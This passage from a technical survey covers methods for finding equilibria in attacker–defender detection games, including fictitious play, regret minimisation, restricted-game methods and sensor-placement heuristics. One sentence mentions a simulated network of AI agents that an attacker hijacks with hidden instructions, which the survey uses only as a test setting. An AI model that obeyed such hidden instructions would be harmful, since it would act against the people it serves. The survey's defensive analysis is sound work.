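Confirming that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium requires ruling out every profitable deviation. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Serna, 2026) treats checking whether a strategy is a best response as a separate computational problem from finding one. A program can check every alternative in a small game, but in a large one it often relies on a heuristic to search for deviations. If the heuristic misses a profitable deviation, the program can wrongly report an equilibrium.

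This can happen with only three systems. In an invented example, an undetected attack does damage of 8 on system $x$ and 2 each on $y$ and $z$, and the damage adds up across the systems attacked. Each detector has a high threshold, at which it never raises an alarm, and a low one, at which it misses 30% of attacks. False alarms at the low threshold cause a loss of 1 on $x$ and 3 each on $y$ and $z$. As before, one alarm stops the whole attack.

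Suppose a program's candidate equilibrium is a low threshold on $x$ only and an attack on all three systems. The expected damage is 12 × 0.3 = 3.6, and the defender's total loss is 4.6. The program checks the defender's seven other options, and the smallest loss among them is 5.08. It then searches greedily for a better attack. Starting with $x$ gives a payoff of 2.4, adding $y$ raises it to 3.0, and adding $z$ raises it to 3.6, which is the candidate attack. The program has found no improvement for either side, so it reports a pure equilibrium.

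But an attack on $y$ and $z$ alone can't set off an alarm, and it earns the attacker 4. Once the attacker switches to it, the low threshold on $x$ produces only false alarms, so the defender raises it. The attacker then attacks all three systems for a payoff of 12, the defender lowers the threshold on $x$ again, and the cycle repeats. Checking the other threshold combinations the same way shows that this game has no pure equilibrium.

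Any profitable deviation proves that a pair of strategies isn't an equilibrium, whatever method the program used to find the deviation, but failing to find one proves nothing unless the search was complete. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* makes this explicit for a method that looks for equilibria among a limited selection of strategies. If neither side can gain by deviating, the result is an equilibrium of the full game, provided that the program computes both sides' best responses exactly. To find the best mix for the defender to announce, the program would also have to consider every attack that the defender might want to induce, including those it has never generated.

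In the paper's tests on 100 random networks with seven nodes, the defender's payoff was usually very close to its payoff at an equilibrium of the full game. In one network it differed by 15.69% of the range of possible payoffs, although the program had found no profitable deviation for either side. An exhaustive check of the routes found no better response for the attacker, so either the search missed a better placement of sensors or the game has several equilibria with different payoffs. Both explanations are consistent with the measured gains of zero.

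The results for the 18 water sensors have a similar weakness. Laszka and colleagues tuned the thresholds against greedy attacks only. Greedy search did well on random miss rates, but minimising the loss from greedy attacks favours any thresholds at which greedy search misses the best attack. The calculated loss for the tuned thresholds may therefore be too low. The calculated loss for uniform thresholds is probably right, because greedy search always found a best attack when the miss rates were equal in the tests with up to ten sensors. The advantage of the tuned thresholds may therefore be smaller than 18%.

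A computer could settle this within seconds by trying all 262,144 attacks against the final thresholds. With 60 sensors, the same check would take about 37 years at a billion attacks per second.

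## Methods that work when sweeps do not

A best-response sweep can't converge in the three-level game, because each player reacts only to the opponent's latest move and the game's only equilibrium is mixed. Other methods that use best responses can find mixed equilibria, some by averaging over many rounds of play and others by solving a series of small games.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. If three quarters of past attacks had intensity 2 and the rest had intensity 3, the defender picks the threshold with the lowest expected loss against that mixture. The defender picks a single threshold each round, but the frequencies of both players' choices can approach a mixed equilibrium. George Brown proposed the method around 1950, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies always approach the set of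 equilibria in a zero-sum game. The choices depend only on best responses, so her theorem also covers any game that has the same best responses as a zero-sum game.

One such game is the version of the three-level game with damages of 6, 8 and 10. Suppose both players start at level 3, move at the same time, and keep their last choice if it ties for best. In round 2 the defender lowers the threshold to 2, and in round 3 the attacker drops to intensity 2. In a sweep, the defender would now lower the threshold to 1 immediately. In fictitious play it waits until round 7, when four of the six past attacks have had intensity 2 and threshold 1 has become the cheapest choice against the average. The frequencies develop as follows:

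| Rounds | Thresholds 1, 2, 3 | Intensities 1, 2, 3 | Defender's cost if the attacker best-responds | Defender's cost if the defender best-responds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40%, 50%, 10% | 10%, 70%, 20% | 9.80 | 7.60 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 28%, 19%, 53% | 15%, 75%, 10% | 8.34 | 7.90 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 19.4%, 18.1%, 62.5% | 17%, 63%, 20% | 8.17 | 8.02 | 0.15 |
| Equilibrium | 25%, 15%, 60% | 17.5%, 62.5%, 20% | 8.05 | 8.05 | 0 |

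The choices themselves never settle. From round 797 to round 922, the defender uses threshold 3 and the attacker uses intensity 2. The attacker then switches to intensity 3, and 32 rounds later the defender lowers the threshold to 2.

The gap in the last column measures exploitability, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from their average play. It is zero only at an equilibrium, and an operator can calculate it after any round without knowing the equilibrium. In a game like this one, the equilibrium cost lies between the two best-response costs, so after 1,000 rounds the operator knows the equilibrium cost is between 8.02 and 8.17.

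### How slow fictitious play can be

Between rounds 100 and 1,000, the gap shrinks by a factor of about three, roughly in line with $t^{-1/2}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof guarantees a rate of only $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ when the players have $m$ and $n$ strategies. With 40 thresholds and 40 intensities, halving the guaranteed gap would take $2^{78}$, or about $3\times10^{23}$, times as many rounds.

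Karlin's conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved it when players may break ties in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten strategies per player and no ties after the first round, in which the gap shrinks only at the rate $t^{-1/3}$.

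Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that no fixed power of $t$ bounds the convergence rate for all games. For every whole number $k \geq 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ strategies per player in which the gap shrinks at a rate of $t^{-1/k}$. With 76 strategies the rate is $t^{-1/8}$, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. These games are artificial, and Abernethy and colleagues cite classes of games in which the $t^{-1/2}$ rate does hold under suitable tie-breaking rules. An operator with a large threshold game should therefore measure the gap rather than assume a rate.

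### Shapley's counterexample

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge outside zero-sum games. In his example, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first player gets 1 if the numbers match. The second gets 1 if its number is one higher than the first's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. Every other payoff is zero. At the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

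Suppose both players start at 1 and again keep their last choice when tied. The first player chooses 1 for 3 rounds, 2 for 11, 3 for 31, 1 for 73, 2 for 164 and 3 for 359. Each run is more than twice as long as the one before, so by the end of each run the player has chosen the latest number in more than half of all rounds so far. The frequencies keep swinging and never settle at one third.

Fictitious play also converges in some games that aren't zero-sum. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), Monderer and Shapley proved this for potential games, but convergence takes exponential time in the worst case. Neither their result nor Robinson's covers the original three-level game, which has an improvement cycle and isn't equivalent to a zero-sum game.

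### Fictitious play for intrusion response

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) applies fictitious play to a company network in which the defender decides when to act on alerts. The defender can take seven actions in a fixed order, starting with revoking user certificates and ending with blocking all outside traffic. The attacker decides when to start an intrusion and when to stop it. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker sees everything the defender sees.

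The defender uses the alerts to update its estimated probability that an intrusion is under way. Hammar and Stadler prove that, for any attacker strategy, the defender has a best response that takes the next action once this probability reaches a threshold, so it doesn't need a more complicated strategy based on the whole history of alerts. The threshold rises or stays the same as the defender uses up its actions. The proof assumes that more alerts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, which held almost everywhere in the measured data. The attacker also has a threshold-shaped best response if the defender becomes more likely to act as its estimate rises.

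A best response consists of only seven thresholds for the defender and 14 for the attacker. To find them, the program simulates the game with slightly higher and slightly lower thresholds, moves them in the better direction, and repeats. It then adds the resulting thresholds to that player's list. Each player's current strategy is to pick at random from its own list.

Hammar and Stadler trained these strategies in a simulation based on 23,000 time-steps of measurements, and tested them on a working copy of a 31-device network. Exploitability levelled off at a small value after about 100 rounds. It fell much faster than with neural fictitious self-play, a general method that doesn't use the threshold structure. The trained attacker's intrusions lasted an average of two 30-second time-steps against the trained defender, compared with three against a fixed rule based on the intrusion detector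 Snort. The fixed rules tested did worse as the attacker learned.

The exploitability figures could be too low, because the program only approximates the best responses it uses to measure them.

### Regret minimisation

Anyone who has seen the past attacks can work out a fictitious-play defender's next threshold. In the original three-level game, an attacker who does this can match every threshold, so the defender loses at least 10 per round. Regret minimisation avoids this predictability by randomising the threshold.

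A defender's average regret is the difference between its average cost and the average cost of the best fixed threshold, chosen with hindsight. If $K(x,y)$ is the expected cost when the defender uses mix $x$ and the attacker mix $y$, the average regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac1T\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T}K(x_i,y_i)-\min_s\sum_{i=1}^{T}K(s,y_i)\right].$$

The multiplicative weights method keeps regret low by giving every threshold a weight, reducing the weight after each round according to the loss that threshold would have incurred, and drawing the next threshold with probability proportional to its weight. With $N$ thresholds, losses within a range of $R$ and a suitable step size, its average regret over $T$ rounds is at most $R\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, whatever the attacker does.

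In a zero-sum game, low regret on both sides means that average play is close to an equilibrium. Let $\bar K$ be the defender's average cost, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the two players' average mixes, and $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_A$ their average regrets. The attacker wants the cost to be high, so

$$\max_t K(\bar x,t)-\varepsilon_A=\bar K=\min_s K(s,\bar y)+\varepsilon_D.$$

The difference between the maximum and the minimum is the exploitability gap, and it equals $\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D$. If both regrets go to zero, so does the gap.

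In other games, low regret guarantees less. It ensures only that neither player would have averaged much more over the past rounds by always using one fixed strategy. If neither would have gained at all, the distribution of their paired choices is called a coarse correlated equilibrium. It need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices can be correlated. In Shapley's game, for example, the players can rotate through the six pairs of numbers at which one of them wins. Each then earns 1/2 on average, while any fixed number would have earned 1/3, so neither has any regret. If they drew their numbers independently with the same frequencies, each would earn only 1/3.

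Regret minimisation protects the defender even without an equilibrium. In the original three-level game, it keeps the defender's long-run average cost to at most 7.83 against any sequence of attacks, provided the attacker doesn't see each threshold draw in advance.

The number of rounds needed to reach a given regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. Going from three thresholds to $10^{18}$ combinations therefore requires only about 38 times as many rounds, if the range of costs stays the same. But no computer can store and update $10^{18}$ weights. A related method, follow the perturbed leader, adds random noise to each strategy's past total and picks the best. It replaces the list of weights with a routine that finds the best strategy, but with many detectors that search can be NP-hard.

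### Regret when the attacker reacts

Ordinary regret holds the past attacks fixed, although a different threshold might have led to different attacks. In the original three-level game, a defender with no regret can still lose 7.83 per round, compared with 6.05 under the best announced mix.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, use Stackelberg regret, which compares the defender's loss with the loss under the best fixed detection strategy, given the attacks that strategy would have provoked. They extend Dritsoula and colleagues' model to several types of attacker and to losses from detection that vary between attacks. As in the earlier model, the attacker gains what the defender loses, except for losses from false alarms.

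The number of possible classifiers is enormous, but the defender needs to choose only one number per type of attacker, the cap $G_i$ on what type $i$ can gain on average. Suppose an attack $v$ earns type $i$ an amount $r_i(v)$ if undetected and costs it $\ell_i(v)$ if detected. With detection probability $\pi(v)$, the attacker expects $r_i(v)-\pi(v)\,(r_i(v)+\ell_i(v))$. The lowest detection probability that keeps every type at or below its cap is

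$$\pi_G(v)=\max\left\{0,\ \max_i\frac{r_i(v)-G_i}{r_i(v)+\ell_i(v)}\right\}.$$

The defender can produce these probabilities by drawing a random threshold between 0 and 1 and raising an alarm if $\pi_G(v)$ reaches it. This solves the earlier tax problem, in which the defender had to check a small fraud more often than a large one. With a cap of zero, the formula gives detection probabilities of 1/2 for the small fraud and 1/4 for the large one.

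Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 European card payments. A fraudster gains the amount of the payment if the bank misses the fraud and nothing otherwise. The bank should therefore flag a payment of $A$ euros with probability $1-G/A$ if $A$ is above the cap $G$. If blocking an honest payment costs the bank 0.6% of its amount, the bank flags payments of 700 euros about 90% of the time, which corresponds to a cap of about 70 euros. If the cost is 7.4%, the rate falls to about 10% and the cap rises to about 630 euros.

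The defender can also learn the caps as cases arrive, without knowing how common attacks are or how harmless users behave. After an attack by type $i$, it lowers $G_i$ a little. After a harmless case that it might have flagged, it raises whichever cap determined the detection probability. The total Stackelberg regret after $T$ cases is at most

$$\frac{D^2\sqrt T}{2}+\left(\sqrt T-\frac12\right)L^2.$$

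Here $D$ measures the range of possible caps, and $L$ is the largest change in loss per unit change in the caps. If the defender instead learned a detection probability for every possible case, $D^2$ would be the number of possible cases, which is about a billion with 30 yes-or-no features. When the defender learns the caps, $D$ does not depend on the number of possible cases.

The bound is still weak for the card payments. In units of the largest payment, 25,691 euros, $D$ and $L$ are both 1. After 284,807 payments, the bound allows an average regret of about 72 euros per payment. A bank that never flagged anything would lose at most 44 euros per payment, because only 0.172% of the payments are fraudulent. Actual regret may be far lower, but the theorem guarantees little until the bank has seen many more payments. The theorem also assumes that attackers always best-respond to the current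 caps and that the bank learns each attacker's type afterwards.

### Restricted games

A restricted-game method starts with a few strategies on each side and adds others only when a player would use them. It is also known as the double-oracle method, because it relies on two routines, or oracles, that find best responses. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe the steps:

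1. Choose one or more starting strategies for each player.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game that contains only these strategies.
3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix among all the strategies of the full game.
4. If neither best response improves on the equilibrium, stop. Otherwise add the improving strategies and return to step 2.

Starting from threshold 3 and intensity 3, the original three-level game develops like this:

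| Thresholds in the game | Intensities in the game | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Improvement found in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | threshold 3, intensity 3 | threshold 2 lowers the defender's cost from 12 to 2 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | threshold 2, intensity 3 | intensity 2 raises the attacker's payoff from −2 to 2 |
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | thresholds with probabilities 1/5 and 4/5, intensities with 5/6 and 1/6 | threshold 1 lowers the defender's cost from 8.67 to 7 |
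| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | threshold 1, intensity 2 with probability at least 5/8 | intensity 1 raises the attacker's payoff from −2 to 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | thresholds with probabilities 1/4, 3/20 and 3/5, intensities with 5/24, 5/8 and 1/6 | none |

The method has to add every strategy here because it can stop only at an equilibrium of the full game, and the only such equilibrium uses all three thresholds and all three intensities. A small gain at one step doesn't mean that the method is about to finish. The defender gains 1.67 in the third restricted game, and the attacker then gains 3 in the fourth.

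In a finite game the method always stops, because each step before the last adds at least one new strategy. It also works when the game isn't zero-sum, but finding an equilibrium of a large restricted game can then be hard. The method reduces computation most when an equilibrium uses few strategies. In Yan and colleagues' test of alert inspections, for example, the best mix used only four of 24 possible orders.

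Zhang and Sandholm report that the method usually needs only tens or hundreds of steps, even in very large games. But they prove that it can need exponentially many, even when an equilibrium has just one strategy per player. In their example, two players each name a number, and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. At the only equilibrium, both players name the highest number allowed. A best response never exceeds the highest number already in the restricted game by more than one, so each step can raise that number by at most one. With $2^{30}$ numbers and random starting points, the method takes more than 350 million steps on average, although a game with only a few dozen or a few hundred states can describe the same choices.

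When an attacker and a defender undercut each other on a fine grid of thresholds, progress can be similarly slow, because each best response may be only one step below the previous one.

As in the earlier example of a false equilibrium, the stopping test is conclusive only if both best-response routines are exact. A heuristic gives only a lower bound on exploitability. But if a routine is guaranteed to get within 0.1 of the best payoff and finds no improvement, the player can't gain more than 0.1 by deviating.

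### Heuristics for placing sensors

Finding exact best responses is NP-hard in the network game of *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, so the paper develops two heuristics. One searches for a fixed placement of sensors that the attacker can see. It starts with the strongest sensor on every link, which usually exceeds the budget, the server capacity or the limit on false alarms. It then weakens or removes sensors one at a time, choosing each time the change that frees the most overused resources per unit of lost payoff. Once the placement is within all three limits, it repeatedly makes the best upgrade or swap until none helps. It recalculates the attacker's best routes for every placement it considers.

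The paper tested this search in 3,500 cases, on networks small enough to check every placement:

| Method | Found a best placement | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding sensors one at a time | 14.4% | 42.9% | 78.0% |
| Removing sensors only | 23.1% | 8.7% | 75.5% |
| Removing sensors, then upgrades and swaps | 47.3% | 3.64% | 48.4% |

The losses are percentages of the range of possible defender payoffs. Adding sensors one at a time probably does so badly because, as with tuning one detector at a time, a single change may only divert the attacker elsewhere. In the largest networks, with eight nodes, the full heuristic evaluated about 400 placements, compared with about 57,000 for a complete search.

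The paper's second heuristic is a restricted-game method for random placements. It uses the placement search to find the defender's best responses. For the attacker, it considers the best routes against each placement and also routes that are short on average, where a link's length is the negative logarithm of its miss rate. Averaging lengths favours routes that are fairly safe against every placement, which can exclude the best route. Suppose the defender uses two placements with equal probability. One route gets the attacker through with probability 1 against the first placement and 0.01 against the second, while another has probability 0.3 against both. The first route is better, with an average probability of 0.505, but the second is shorter on average. The program therefore generates several routes to each target and calculates their average probabilities of success before choosing.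 With eight such routes per target, it found a best response in 99.2% of 1,000 tests.

On networks small enough to solve completely, the defender's payoff differed from its full-game payoff by an average of 0.466% of the payoff range at a Nash equilibrium, and by 0.433% when the defender announces its mixed strategy. On the smallest networks, which had only four nodes, the average difference was about 2%, even though the program found the attacker's best response every time. On networks with ten nodes, 13 of the 100 Nash calculations didn't finish, and no complete solution was available for comparison. The small average differences therefore show little about large networks.

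### Games whose payoffs come from a simulator

In a realistic network, estimating even a single payoff can take a lot of computation, because the operator has to run a simulator many times with the same pair of strategies. A restricted game with $n_D$ defender strategies and $n_A$ attacker strategies has $n_Dn_A$ such pairs. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) reduces the number of pairs the operator has to simulate.

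To check an equilibrium of the restricted game, it is enough to know how every defender strategy does against the attacks in use, and how every attack does against the defender strategies in use. If the equilibrium uses $s_D$ defender strategies and $s_A$ attacks, the number of pairs is

$$B^*=n_Ds_A+n_As_D-s_Ds_A.$$

The last term avoids counting some pairs twice. With 21 strategies on each side and two in use on each side, $B^*$ is 80 of the 441 pairs. With 12 in use on each side, it is 360, so there is little to save. In the three-level game, $B^*$ is 9, which is the whole table.

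The equilibrium isn't known in advance, so Lanier and colleagues' program estimates it from the payoffs simulated so far and predicts the missing payoffs with a learned model. It then simulates the strategy pairs that the estimated equilibrium uses most and whose predicted payoffs are least certain, along with a few random pairs. The random pairs are necessary because the model can assign low uncertainty to wrong predictions for strategies it represents as similar.

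Lanier and colleagues measure exploitability as the larger of the two players' possible gains, as a fraction of the payoff range. They compared methods in two artificial games with 21 strategies per side, simulating only 5% of the pairs in each restricted game:

| | Game with few strategies in use | Game with many strategies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Best competing method with the same budget | 0.091 | 0.222 |
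| Simulating every pair | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Simulating every pair took about three times as many runs as the paper's method. In the game with few strategies in use, the difference in results could be due to chance. In the other game, simulating every pair was clearly better, as expected from the large $B^*$.

They also tested the method on two simulated computer networks, one made up of AI agents that an attacker can hijack with hidden instructions. On both networks, the method reached the lowest exploitability with the fewest simulations. These tests were small, with 11 and 13 pairs left to simulate.

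The method also gives an upper bound on exploitability, even when some payoffs are missing. To compute it, the program assigns the highest possible payoff to every deviation not yet simulated and adds a margin for simulation noise. But the bound covers only strategies already in the restricted game. Programs for such networks usually find new strategies by reinforcement learning, which may miss the best response, so a low bound doesn't rule out a better attack outside the restricted game.

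### Comparing the methods

| Method | What converges | Condition | Main cost | What it can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | frequencies of past choices | zero-sum or equivalent game, or potential game | one best response per player and round, possibly for very many rounds | the exploitability of average play, if best responses are exact |
| Regret minimisation | average mixes | zero-sum game with low regret on both sides | updating every strategy, or solving a noisy best-response problem, each round | a limit on average regret, in any game |
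| Learning caps on attackers' gains (Roussillon and Loiseau) | average loss, towards that of the best fixed strategy | attackers best-respond, and their gain is the defender's loss apart from false alarms | one small update per case | a limit on Stackelberg regret |
| Restricted games | equilibrium of the restricted game | finite game and exact best responses | one equilibrium and two best responses per step, possibly exponentially many steps | an exact equilibrium when neither side can improve |
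| Search for a fixed placement (*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*) | one placement | finite number of placements | hundreds of evaluations in the small tests | that none of the upgrades or swaps it tried helps |
| Restricted games with heuristic responses (same paper) | a restricted solution | the search finds no new strategy, or reaches its step limit | repeated heuristic searches | any improvement it finds, but not the absence of others |
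| Selective simulation (Lanier and colleagues) | estimated equilibrium of the restricted game | accurate payoffs for the pairs that matter | about $B^*$ simulated pairs for a full check | a limit on exploitability within the restricted game |
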